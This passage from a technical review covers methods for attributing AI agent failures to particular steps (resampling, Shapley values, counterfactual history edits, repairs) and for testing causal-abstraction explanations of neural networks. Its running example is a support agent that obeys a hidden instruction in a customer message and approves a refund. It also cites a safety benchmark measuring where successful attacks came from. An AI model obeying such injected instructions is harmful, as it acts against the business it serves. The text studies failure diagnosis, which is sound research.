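| Resample | The agent draws its action again from the same state | Let it decide again |
| Action | Someone chooses the action | Make it write "refuse" |
| Observation | Someone replaces a tool's result | Make the record say the order was late |
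| Context | Someone edits the history the agent sees | Delete the hidden instruction |
| Policy | A different model takes over from this step on | Let another model decide |

Resampling is the basis of the attribution, because it changes nothing about the agent or its situation. To test step k:

1. Keep every action before step k as it was.
2. Draw step k again, from the same model in the same state.
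3. Let the agent continue to the end, making every later decision afresh.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the run still fails.

The observed run failed, so the effect of step k is

effect(k) = 1 − P(failure | step k redrawn)

and the program reports it with a confidence interval.

Suppose the support agent follows the hidden instruction in 60% of runs, and always goes on to approve once it has written "approve" in its notes.

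| Step redrawn | Runs that still end in a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | 0.4 |
| Decide | 60% | 0.4 |
| Issue the payment | 100% | 0 |
| Write to the customer | 100% | 0 |

The lookup has an effect of 0.4 even though the lookup itself didn't matter, because redrawing it makes the agent decide again, and 40% of the time it decides differently. Any early step's measured effect can include the effect of a later step in this way, so the largest effect doesn't identify the cause. Shah instead picks the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which here is the decision, and calls it the point of commitment because redrawing only the steps after it no longer prevents the failure.

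This avoids the mistake of blaming the payment, which only carried out the decision. But the rule has two weaknesses that Shah doesn't discuss. First, its result depends on how many times someone reruns the agent. Suppose the agent forgets to make the payment 2% of the time. An effect of 0.02 would be hard to detect reliably with 20 continuations, but with 1,000 it would be clearly above zero, and anyone following the rule would then blame the payment. Setting a minimum effect size would fix this, but someone has to choose it.

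Second, resampling can find a cause only where the agent might have acted differently by chance. An agent that always obeys hidden instructions in a message will always approve the refund, so every step has an effect of zero and the rule identifies no step as the cause. Finding the cause requires a context intervention that deletes the instruction from the message. Resampling shows when the agent's choices could still have changed the outcome, but finding out what drove a choice requires guessing at an influence and removing it.

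When a run ends because the agent gives up, the method can give an answer where Naagarajan and Streif's search finds none. If the agent would often have carried on when its last step was redrawn, the decision to give up has an effect, even though success was still possible afterwards.

### A failure that needs two mistakes

Some failures happen only when more than one thing goes wrong. Suppose a run has two steps and fails only if both go wrong. Each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 whenever the agent resamples it, and in the observed run both went wrong.

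Redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2, so the run fails again with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the effect is 0.91. Redrawing step 2 alone leaves the first mistake in place, so the run fails with probability 0.3, and the effect is 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 0.91, so the sum counts part of the effect twice.

Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values, using the formula that SHAP applies to features. Here the players are the agent's steps, and v(S) is the chance of failure when the steps in S keep their actual actions and the agent resamples its actions at the other steps.

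| Steps kept as they were | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Step 1 | 0.30 |
| Step 2 | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Keeping step 1 raises the chance of failure by 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it comes first in the order, and by 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 if it comes second, for an average of 0.455. Step 2 gets the same score, so the two scores add up to 0.91. Shah's program estimated them by sampling as 0.44 and 0.45, and assigned the small remainder to a third step that made no difference.

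The latest-step rule would name only step 2, but both mistakes are but-for causes, because the run would have succeeded if either step had gone right. If either mistake alone had been enough to cause the failure, the rule would name the earlier step instead.

| | Both mistakes needed | Either mistake enough |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of redrawing step 1 (and so step 2) | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Effect of redrawing step 2 | 0.70 | 0 |
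| Shapley value of each step | 0.455 | 0.245 |
| Step that the rule names | 2 | 1 |

In the last column, the first mistake already guarantees the failure, so nothing the agent does at step 2 can help. The rule identifies the last chance to save the run, which helps in deciding where to put a check, but it doesn't identify every mistake. Shapley values share the credit more sensibly, but they give the two steps equal scores in both columns, so the proportions alone can't distinguish a failure that needed both mistakes from one that either mistake could cause.

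Shapley values for a real agent also require odd combinations of steps. Redrawing step 1 while keeping step 2 could make the agent pay a refund right after writing "refuse" in its notes. SHAP has the same problem when it combines a tiny salary with enormous savings.

Shah tested the method only on two synthetic causal models with known answers, this one and a three-step model whose middle step decides the outcome. The method gave the right answer for both. This is a good check on the calculations, but it doesn't show whether the method finds the causes of failures in real agents. Shah's demonstrations also use mock tools, because a continuation that makes a real payment can't be undone. Shah warns that the results become noisier if a language model judges the outcome.

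### Restoring the state and changing the history

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes a standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Anyone who makes such a claim should either restore the agent to a state from the middle of the run, change only the history it sees, and let it continue, or use an estimation method that has already passed tests of this kind.

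A measurement by Pakhomov and Nijkamp illustrates the risk of relying on finished runs. They analysed 24,000 runs from a safety benchmark, many of which contained attacks, and found that responses from online services had delivered 84.9% of the successful attacks. But the benchmark's designers had put most of the attacks there to begin with, in 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio comparing service responses with local files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show whether service responses are any more dangerous.

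They distinguish four ways to change a history. The examples are again for a support agent.

| Kind of change | What the agent sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | The same history with its errors corrected | Its false note that the customer qualifies now says the opposite |
| Provenance swap | The same words from a different source | The note now appears to come from a supervisor |
| Placebo | Harmless content of the same length | Small talk replaces the earlier conversation |
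| Counterfactual injection | A new error or outdated fact | A clean message gains a hidden instruction |

All four have precedents. For example, Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a 2026 experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved a wrong claim, word for word, from the model's own thoughts to a message from a user, a tool or memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An investigator who only read the transcript would see the wrong claim but could easily miss how much its source mattered.

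Changing the agent's history while the rest of the world stays fixed measures the direct effect of what the agent sees. The total effect of an event also includes what it did to the world. Suppose the agent mistakenly sets an order's status to "late" in the shop's database and mentions this in its notes. An investigator corrects the notes and lets the agent continue, but it looks up the order, finds "late" and issues a refund anyway. The notes had no direct effect, but the original mistake still caused the refund. To measure the total effect, the investigator must restart the agent from before the mistake or correct the database as well. Shah's redrawing measures total effects because everything after the redrawn step happens again.

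The part that goes through the world can be large. In ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents fix a series of bugs in one program. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the program to a correct version before each bug, but 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work.

### Checking that a restored run is the same run

These tests assume that the restored agent is in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report a replay certificate, the measured rate of agreement between restored runs and the run they are supposed to reproduce. They found no certificate in any of the related methods they examined. Shah's program can report how often a replayed agent repeats its original actions, but Shah's paper gives no figure.

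The researchers show why this matters with an experiment that involves no language model. A scripted program works through tasks with tools that fail at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. The failures come from a random stream, a long sequence of numbers completely determined by a starting value called the seed. The researchers took snapshots of 24 states partway through, restored each one and compared what followed with the original, live run. The table gives the number of states for which the two differed.

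| How the researchers continued the run | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Run everything again with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Rebuild the state by repeating the recorded steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restore the snapshot, with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restore the snapshot and the position in the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

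The snapshots were identical byte for byte, and the five restored copies of each state matched in all 24 cases. The copies were still wrong because the snapshots didn't record how much of the random stream the live run had already used. Every copy restarted the stream from the beginning and got the same wrong sequence of tool failures.

A researcher who tested replay by comparing copies with each other would have seen them agree and concluded that replay was perfect. Copies that share their random numbers also can't be used to estimate probabilities. Five of them amount to one continuation repeated five times, so a method like Shah's, which counts how often a run fails, would have a sample of one.

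Estimating how likely a failure is doesn't require exact replay, as long as restored runs behave like live ones on average, with fresh random numbers each time. Exact replay may not be possible anyway if the model runs on another company's computers, because hosted models can vary even on settings meant to remove randomness. One reason is that the arithmetic depends on how many requests the computer handles together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of the four comparisons matched, whereas all 34 calls matched on a system they controlled.

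Their experiment shows that this fault can happen, but not how much it matters in practice. The program retried failed calls until they worked, so every run ended with the same result. Nobody has measured whether such differences change what a language-model agent does. The standard is also still a proposal, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed but not run an experiment that would follow it in full.

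### Repairing a step

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for steps in a failed run where a correction would have led to success. For each step, a language model suggests up to three corrected versions, each changing as little as possible. The program substitutes one, works out what would have followed, and checks the final answer. A step gets a responsibility score of 1 if any suggestion makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

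| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| SealQA Hard | Questions that need web searches | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| MedBrowseComp | Medical questions that need browsing | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |

The total is approximate, because the figures for MBPP don't add up: 523 successes and 488 failures are more than the 947 tasks listed.

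Many of these repairs are predictions. The program reruns the later steps only where it can execute them, such as with a Python interpreter for MBPP. For the two browsing benchmarks, a language model reads the edited run and predicts whether it would have succeeded. The paper is inconsistent about which method it used for GSM8K. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each browsing benchmark and found 90.9% and 86.2% of them correct, which lowers the repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%.

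A successful repair is also weaker evidence about the cause than it seems, because a good enough correction at one step can make up for a mistake at another. Suppose the lookup step in the refund run is edited to include the remark "this order arrived on time, so no refund is due". The agent might well refuse the refund, and the lookup would score 1 although nothing was wrong with it. CausalFlow reduces this risk by favoring small edits, and in most of the repaired runs only one or two steps scored 1.

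However, the language model that writes the corrections also sees the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer reduced the repair rate by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and by 6 on MedBrowseComp, but it made little difference on GSM8K and helped slightly on MBPP. At least some corrections on the browsing tasks therefore seem to have contained information the agent never had.

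A control would help separate the two explanations. REFLECT, another 2026 method that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, inserts a repair message into a recorded run. For comparison, it also tries a meaningless message and a repair at the wrong step. If a repair at the wrong step works just as well, the repair's success is little evidence of where the failure came from.

Repairing a failure may not require finding its cause. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without looking for a cause. This repaired 80.3% of the failures on MBPP, almost twice CausalFlow's rate, though with larger edits.

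### Crashes in simulation

Re-running an agent is much easier when its whole environment is simulated. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. The simulation involves no chance, so testing any change takes only one run. The causal model has the same form as the one for images, but with a yes-or-no variable for each obstacle instead of each pixel. An explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that would still cause the crash if all the others were removed.

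Elimelech and colleagues had to adapt this in two ways. First, they limit the explanation to obstacles that the car observed. Without this limit, the explanation for an early crash could be a set of obstacles at the end of the track, which the car never saw but which would cause a crash on their own. The limit partly solves the problem of Alice's unexamined credit without requiring a model of every step. Second, they count two crashes as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle, because removing an obstacle may save the car from one crash and send it into another.

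Across 32 crashes, the median explanation contained two or three obstacles. An exhaustive search tries every set of observed obstacles. A faster search removes obstacles at random in 200 trial runs to estimate each one's degree of responsibility for the crash. It then adds obstacles in order of estimated responsibility until the crash returns, and drops any that aren't needed to cause it.

| Obstacles on the track | Median runs, exhaustive search | Median runs, guided search |
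|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search found explanations of the same median size. It is worth using only on crowded tracks, because with six obstacles the 200 trial runs alone are more than an exhaustive search takes.

An engineer can know which obstacles are enough to cause a crash without knowing how to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to make the car hit obstacle 6. Removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two would not cause it by themselves. The paper uses "necessary explanation" for a minimal set of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash.

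The search for such sets used two driving simulators, with 15 track designs, 15 to 19 obstacles and 100 crashes per design. It was not allowed to remove the obstacle that the car hit, since that answer would be trivial. A guided search needed fewer runs than an exhaustive one in every setting, but the size of the reduction varied a lot. The average fell from 161 runs to 52 on one track with 15 obstacles, but only from 340 to 324 on another with 19.

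Yaacov and colleagues then used these sets to find a safe arrangement as close as possible to the one that led to the crash, moving only the obstacles in a necessary explanation. They compared this method with DeCaF, which learns where to look from earlier successes and failures, and with moving obstacles at random. Each method had 400 runs. In the simpler simulator, the causal method and random search always found a safe arrangement, while DeCaF sometimes failed. In the more realistic one, all three sometimes failed, but the causal method succeeded most often. Its arrangements were also closer to the original in almost every setting. On the hardest sinusoidal track, the average distance was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search.

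This is good evidence that the explanations are useful for changing the outcome, at least in these simulators. The approach is also meant for robots and other autonomous machines, but both papers tested it only on cars. A real crash can't be re-run, so an investigator would need to reproduce it in a simulator before removing anything from the scene. The methods also treat the car's neural network as a single step, so they can establish that obstacle 3 mattered, but not what the network computed when the obstacle came into view.

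## Causal models of a network's internal computation

To find out what the car's network computed, an engineer can read and change every number inside it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as three equations:

- first layer = f₁(input)
- second layer = f₂(first layer)
- output = f₃(second layer)

A neural network's computation is already a structural causal model, with the input as its background condition. Its functions are known exactly, and anyone can intervene by overwriting some of the numbers a layer computes, called its activations, and running the rest of the network. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, contrast this with most of science, where a detailed model of, say, a brain or the weather only approximates something researchers can't access.

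A language model has billions of parameters, too many for anyone to read, so researchers look for a smaller causal model that people can understand and that is still true of the network.

### Causal abstraction

A small causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network. The usual definition has three parts:

1. Each variable in the small model corresponds to a group of the network's units. The groups don't overlap, and some units may belong to no group.
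2. A translation τ turns the activations of a group into a value of its variable.
3. Intervening and translating can happen in either order. For any activations g that someone gives to a group,

τ(network under do(group = g)) = small model under do(variable = τ(g))

The third part requires more than matching outputs. Bank 1 and Bank 2 respond differently when someone forces "failed" to no, so a network with the same outputs as both banks could match one bank's steps and not the other's. If it did, the network's small model would have the named steps needed to answer Alice's question.

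A model can be a causal abstraction without being useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper, notes that every circuit (a part of a network that produces some behaviour) is a perfect interpretation of itself.

### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes the sum of the first two:

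- P = first + second
- output = P + third

To test this, researchers use an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input while setting an internal part to the value it has on another input. For example, they run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations of the part that supposedly holds P. They then run it on (1, 2, 3), replacing that part's activations with the recorded ones. In the small model, P is now 4 + 5 = 9 and the third number is still 3, so the network should output 12 if the hypothesis is right.

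If the network outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test, but a false hypothesis might pass it too. The table shows what the network would output if the part held something else, and includes a second source input for comparison.

| What the part really holds | Swapped in from (4, 5, 6) | Swapped in from (4, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First + second | 12 | 12 |
| Second + third | 12 | 7 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 10 |
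| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

With (4, 5, 6), a part that holds the sum of the last two numbers also gives 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Only the second source separates the two hypotheses, so researchers need many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs that the hypothesis gets right:

accuracy = (pairs where the network's output after the swap matches the prediction) / (all pairs tested)

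*PLOT* (2026) gives this definition and lets the meaning of "matches" depend on the task. A score of 1 means that every swap had the predicted effect.

### Finding the part with a learned map

So far the example has assumed that someone knows where P is. Networks often spread a quantity over many units, and each unit may also carry parts of other quantities. Suppose the adding network has two units in its middle layer:

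- unit 1 = 0.8 × P − 0.6 × third
- unit 2 = 0.6 × P + 0.8 × third

The output is 0.2 × unit 1 + 1.4 × unit 2, which always equals P + third. But swapping either unit alone fails the test. With (1, 2, 3) as input and (4, 5, 6) as the source, swapping unit 1 gives 6.6 and swapping unit 2 gives 14.4.

We can solve this by describing the same two activations using different axes. The combination 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2 equals P, and −0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 equals the third number. If we swap the first combination, keep the second and convert back, unit 1 becomes 5.4 and unit 2 becomes 7.8, and the network outputs exactly 12.

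Distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, learns such a rotation from data. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe the steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the activations of the chosen layer.
2. Copy a few of the rotated coordinates from one run into the other.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the output gets closer to the hypothesis's prediction, and repeat with new pairs.

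The network's own weights never change. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this method to study how the language model Llama does arithmetic.

But the rotation is trained to make the hypothesis succeed, so a high score on the training pairs is weak evidence. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on held-out pairs. Even then, the result depends on how flexible the map is.

### Attribution graphs

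In 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs, which combine a kind of feature attribution with causal tests. An attribution graph shows which internal features of a language model contributed to which others on one prompt. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and their colleagues built these graphs from a substitute for the model.

The substitute replaces the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each position in the text separately, with transcoders. Transcoders are networks trained to imitate those blocks using features that are mostly inactive at any moment, so that people can label the active ones. In Anthropic's version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. For a given prompt, the researchers also freeze the model's attention pattern, which determines how information moves between positions, and the scaling factors that keep activations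 in range.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that freezing removes the remaining non-linear steps between features. The direct effect of one feature on another is then easy to calculate, because it equals how active the first feature is multiplied by how strongly the second responds to it. The graphs are still large, so the paper computes effects only for the 7,500 most influential features, then prunes weak features and arrows for display.

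On the chosen prompt, the substitute reproduces the original exactly because an error term fills in whatever the transcoders miss, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. An exact match therefore doesn't show that the features explain the computation. If a block outputs 10 and the transcoder gives 7, the error term is 3. If the transcoder gives 0, the error term is 10 and the match is still exact, even though the features explain nothing. Without these corrections, the substitute's top prediction agrees with the original's on only about half of prompts from a large text collection, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

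The arrows therefore describe the substitute model, and researchers have to check them against the original. In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". When they suppressed that feature in the original model and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

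Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, call the graph a hypothesis that the intervention turned into a finding. If the explanation had been wrong, "Sacramento" would probably not have appeared. They add that the check is only partly independent, because the features the researchers manipulated still came from the transcoder. The check also doesn't show that the model reached the answer only through the state, since a direct link between Dallas and Austin could exist as well.

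*DifFRACT* (2026) makes this kind of check more systematic for an image generator. It removes one feature at a time from the original generator and compares the measured changes in other features with the graph's predictions. The agreement was similar to that in a related test of a language model by Ameisen and colleagues. However, the 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies rather than a random sample.

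### Reconstruction as a test

Such interventions take a lot of work for each prompt, so researchers have looked for explanations that are easier to produce and check. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in 2026, have two parts. One writes a short English description of a model's activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If h is the original, ĥ the rebuilt version and h̄ the average over many inputs, the score is

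1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average. Three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this tests whether a description identifies the activations, not whether it explains what they do. For example, "a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas" might be enough to rebuild the activations whether or not the model had computed that the state is Texas. A false description could also score well if the second part had learned which activations tend to go with that description. The training objective doesn't require readable English, so the developers first train the describer on written summaries, then penalise it for drifting from that style.

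Interventions can strengthen the evidence for these descriptions. The description of one half-finished couplet mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time, which shows that the activations can influence the rhyme.

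In another case, the researchers changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalised", and the model's choices changed too. They took this as evidence of the model's underlying belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same result would occur if the activations represented the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The intervention shows that the activations affect the model's choices, but not that they represent a belief.

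### Any network can match any algorithm

Interchange interventions have a more general problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every network can be matched perfectly to every algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
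2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activations.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. In the adding network, the input (1, 2, 3) produces unique activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them and compute that P is 3. After the swap, the map can compute that the answer should be 12 and produce activations that make the network output 12. The map has then done the addition, so the test doesn't show whether the network ever computed P.

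Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable. They proved that the second almost certainly holds for an untrained transformer, the usual type of language model, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

A proof that such maps exist doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn them from data, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, a small network received two pairs of items and had to decide whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither, rather than in just one. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer for two of the three algorithms they tested, which suggested that the network stopped keeping the intermediate results there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights.

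The other main experiment used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm first works out the order of the names, then uses that order to pick the answer.

| Model | Could it do the task? | Accuracy with a complex map |
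|---|---|---|
| Random weights, all sizes | no | perfect |
| Trained, 31 and 70 million parameters | no | lower than with random weights |
| Trained, 160 and 410 million parameters | yes | nearly perfect |

The theorem doesn't cover the case in the first row, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A model that has learned nothing about English can't compute who received the mango, so the score in this row measures what the map has learned.

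The maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new material can therefore expose some maps that have memorised their answers. But the perfect scores on random models were also measured on test data, so the new material has to differ from the training data in the right way.

### Many explanations of one network

Several explanations can pass the same tests even without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a computer could check a huge number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

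A network can compute XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is true) in many ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could instead check for either "first but not second" or "second but not first". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 equivalent formulas with up to three levels of AND, OR and NOT.

Researchers used two strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits that reproduce the network's answers by themselves, then interpreted the units in each circuit as logical steps. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network where the algorithm passes every interchange intervention.

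| Strategy | What they found in one network |
|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 perfect circuits, with 45,543 interpretations in total |
| Algorithm first | 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms tested |

Both algorithms matched perfectly. If a lending network passed every test for both Bank 1's steps and Bank 2's, the tests would support two incompatible explanations of why it refused Alice.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In part of a larger network that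 classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network might contain two copies. They also concede that tiny networks may not be representative. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But two rival algorithms would be a problem for Alice, and choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments.

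### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply to the triviality theorem is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the experiments with names, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own ability. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so even the rotations may have learned part of the task. Allowing only rotations also assumes that networks store information along straight lines, and there is growing evidence that they store some of it in other ways.

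Simple maps can be misleading too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that picks "is" or "are" to agree with a sentence's subject. The model might also record whether the subject is a man or a woman without using this to choose the verb. A linear map can still connect the recorded gender to the verb choice.

Suppose unit 1 is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and nothing reads it. Unit 2 controls the verb, which is plural if the unit is positive. Both subjects are singular, so unit 2 is −1 for each. Copying unit 1 from one sentence to the other does nothing. Now describe the same two units with new coordinates:

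- p = unit 1
- q = unit 2 − 2 × unit 1

For "the man", p is −1 and q is 1. If we copy p = 1 from "the woman" and keep q, converting back gives unit 2 = q + 2p = 3, and the model writes "are". This happens because the map carried the information from one unit to the other, but the swap makes the model appear to choose plural verbs for women.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They proved that a linear map can create one whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs cleanly enough and another can change the output. They also proved a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions. In their experiments, a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates produced the false link between gender and verbs in a language model with a billion parameters.

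A second example was a variable that other researchers had seriously proposed. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store the fact that 7 + 4 carries a one. Rotations alone had not found such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did. Swapping in the value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, could change the answer from 91 to 81, as the hypothesis predicts.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether the model uses this variable in normal addition by removing the two directions that the map had found. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. The model apparently depends little on the two directions from the map, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same signal could also be made to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

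The result was different when Sutter and colleagues looked for a feature that the model does use, whether the subject is singular or plural. Sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region where the model writes a singular verb, and sentences with plural subjects lay in the region where it writes a plural one. Plotting the activations in this way is therefore a useful check on a learned map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the features in sparse autoencoders can also merge unrelated directions, and a similar fault in transcoders would affect attribution graphs.

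Part of the problem is that the map mixes units that the network keeps separate. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) worked out which changes of coordinates are always safe. Suppose each concept corresponds to a block of coordinates. Reversible changes within a block, followed by a reordering of the coordinates, preserve every abstraction built on the blocks, as long as we track which block belongs to which concept. Every other reversible change breaks at least one abstraction.

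In one example, a change that mixes two yes-or-no variables turns "set the first to 0" into "copy the second into the first", which is not an ordinary intervention. Two researchers can use this to tell when their descriptions are equivalent, but they need another way to choose which blocks to start with.

Another option is to set a stricter requirement for the abstraction. Lorenz and Tull propose that each equation in the small model should correspond to a particular set of equations in the network, so that the steps match as well as the answers to questions about interventions. Their requirement is purely mathematical so far, and they leave open how often real abstractions would meet it.

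### Testing the parts left out

An explanation of a network usually covers a few of its units and treats the rest as irrelevant. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't test whether the other units are irrelevant, and it checks only the final output. A perfect score therefore doesn't establish causal abstraction in the full sense.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares over thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. It tests them on ten systems with accepted explanations, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a classic computer processor and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, it also includes broken versions, made by changing the explanation, the system or the map between them. A good measure should give the valid explanation a low error and the broken ones a high error.

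Measures based on matching outputs, similar internal patterns or sensitivity to inputs did not reliably tell them apart. Measures based on interventions did much better, but they differed in six tests designed to contain subtle faults.

| Measure | Faults detected, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy | 2 |
| Causal Abstraction Error, without testing the parts left out | 4 |
| Causal Abstraction Error, complete | 6 |

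The Causal Abstraction Error, a measure the researchers devised, is the average difference between the results of random interventions in the small model and in the detailed one. Some of the interventions also add noise to the parts that the explanation leaves out. If those parts are irrelevant, the noise should make no difference. For the adding network, an engineer would add noise to every unit outside the groups for P and the third number and see whether the sum changes.

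About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the faults. Finding rare faults takes more tests, roughly in proportion to 1/p for an explanation that is wrong for a fraction p of inputs, regardless of the network's size. Disturbing the unused parts can also push a system into unusual states, which made a valid explanation look worse in one of the six tests.

They designed both the measure and the faults, so six out of six is less surprising than it would be on someone else's tests. They also acknowledge that the measure evaluates whatever map it is given. It can't rule out a map that someone has made complicated enough to pass, so the triviality theorem is still a problem.

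### Finding where a hypothesis holds

An accuracy of 78% could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere or exactly right for most inputs. Li and colleagues distinguish these cases by testing swaps between many pairs of inputs. They connect two inputs if swaps in both directions have the predicted effect, and look for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.

They first tried this on a small language model they had trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C". At one point inside the model, the hypothesis "this is the final answer" had an accuracy of about 78%. The hypothesis held mainly when "A and B" was false, because then the final answer is just C. This suggested that the model computes "A and B" as a separate step. Repeating the method recovered all the steps and supported "(A and B) or C" over "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same output.

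Another experiment used a model that reads ten short statements, such as who filled a cup with beer, and answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position. Only 24% of pairs were connected. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but poorly for the other six. A simple rule based on position picked out new inputs on which the hypothesis was 90% accurate. A rule based on the model's internal features raised this to 98%.

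Keeping only the inputs on which a hypothesis works is obviously risky. Li and colleagues partly guard against this by predicting which new inputs will belong to the group. But a group can also pass for a trivial reason. In their third experiment, they looked for the part of a model that stores which language people speak in a city. Overall accuracy was 14.3%, but it was about 98% for swaps between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping "English" for "English" should change nothing, so a part that had no effect would also pass. Only swaps between different languages are informative, and most of those failed.

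### Attaching statistical guarantees

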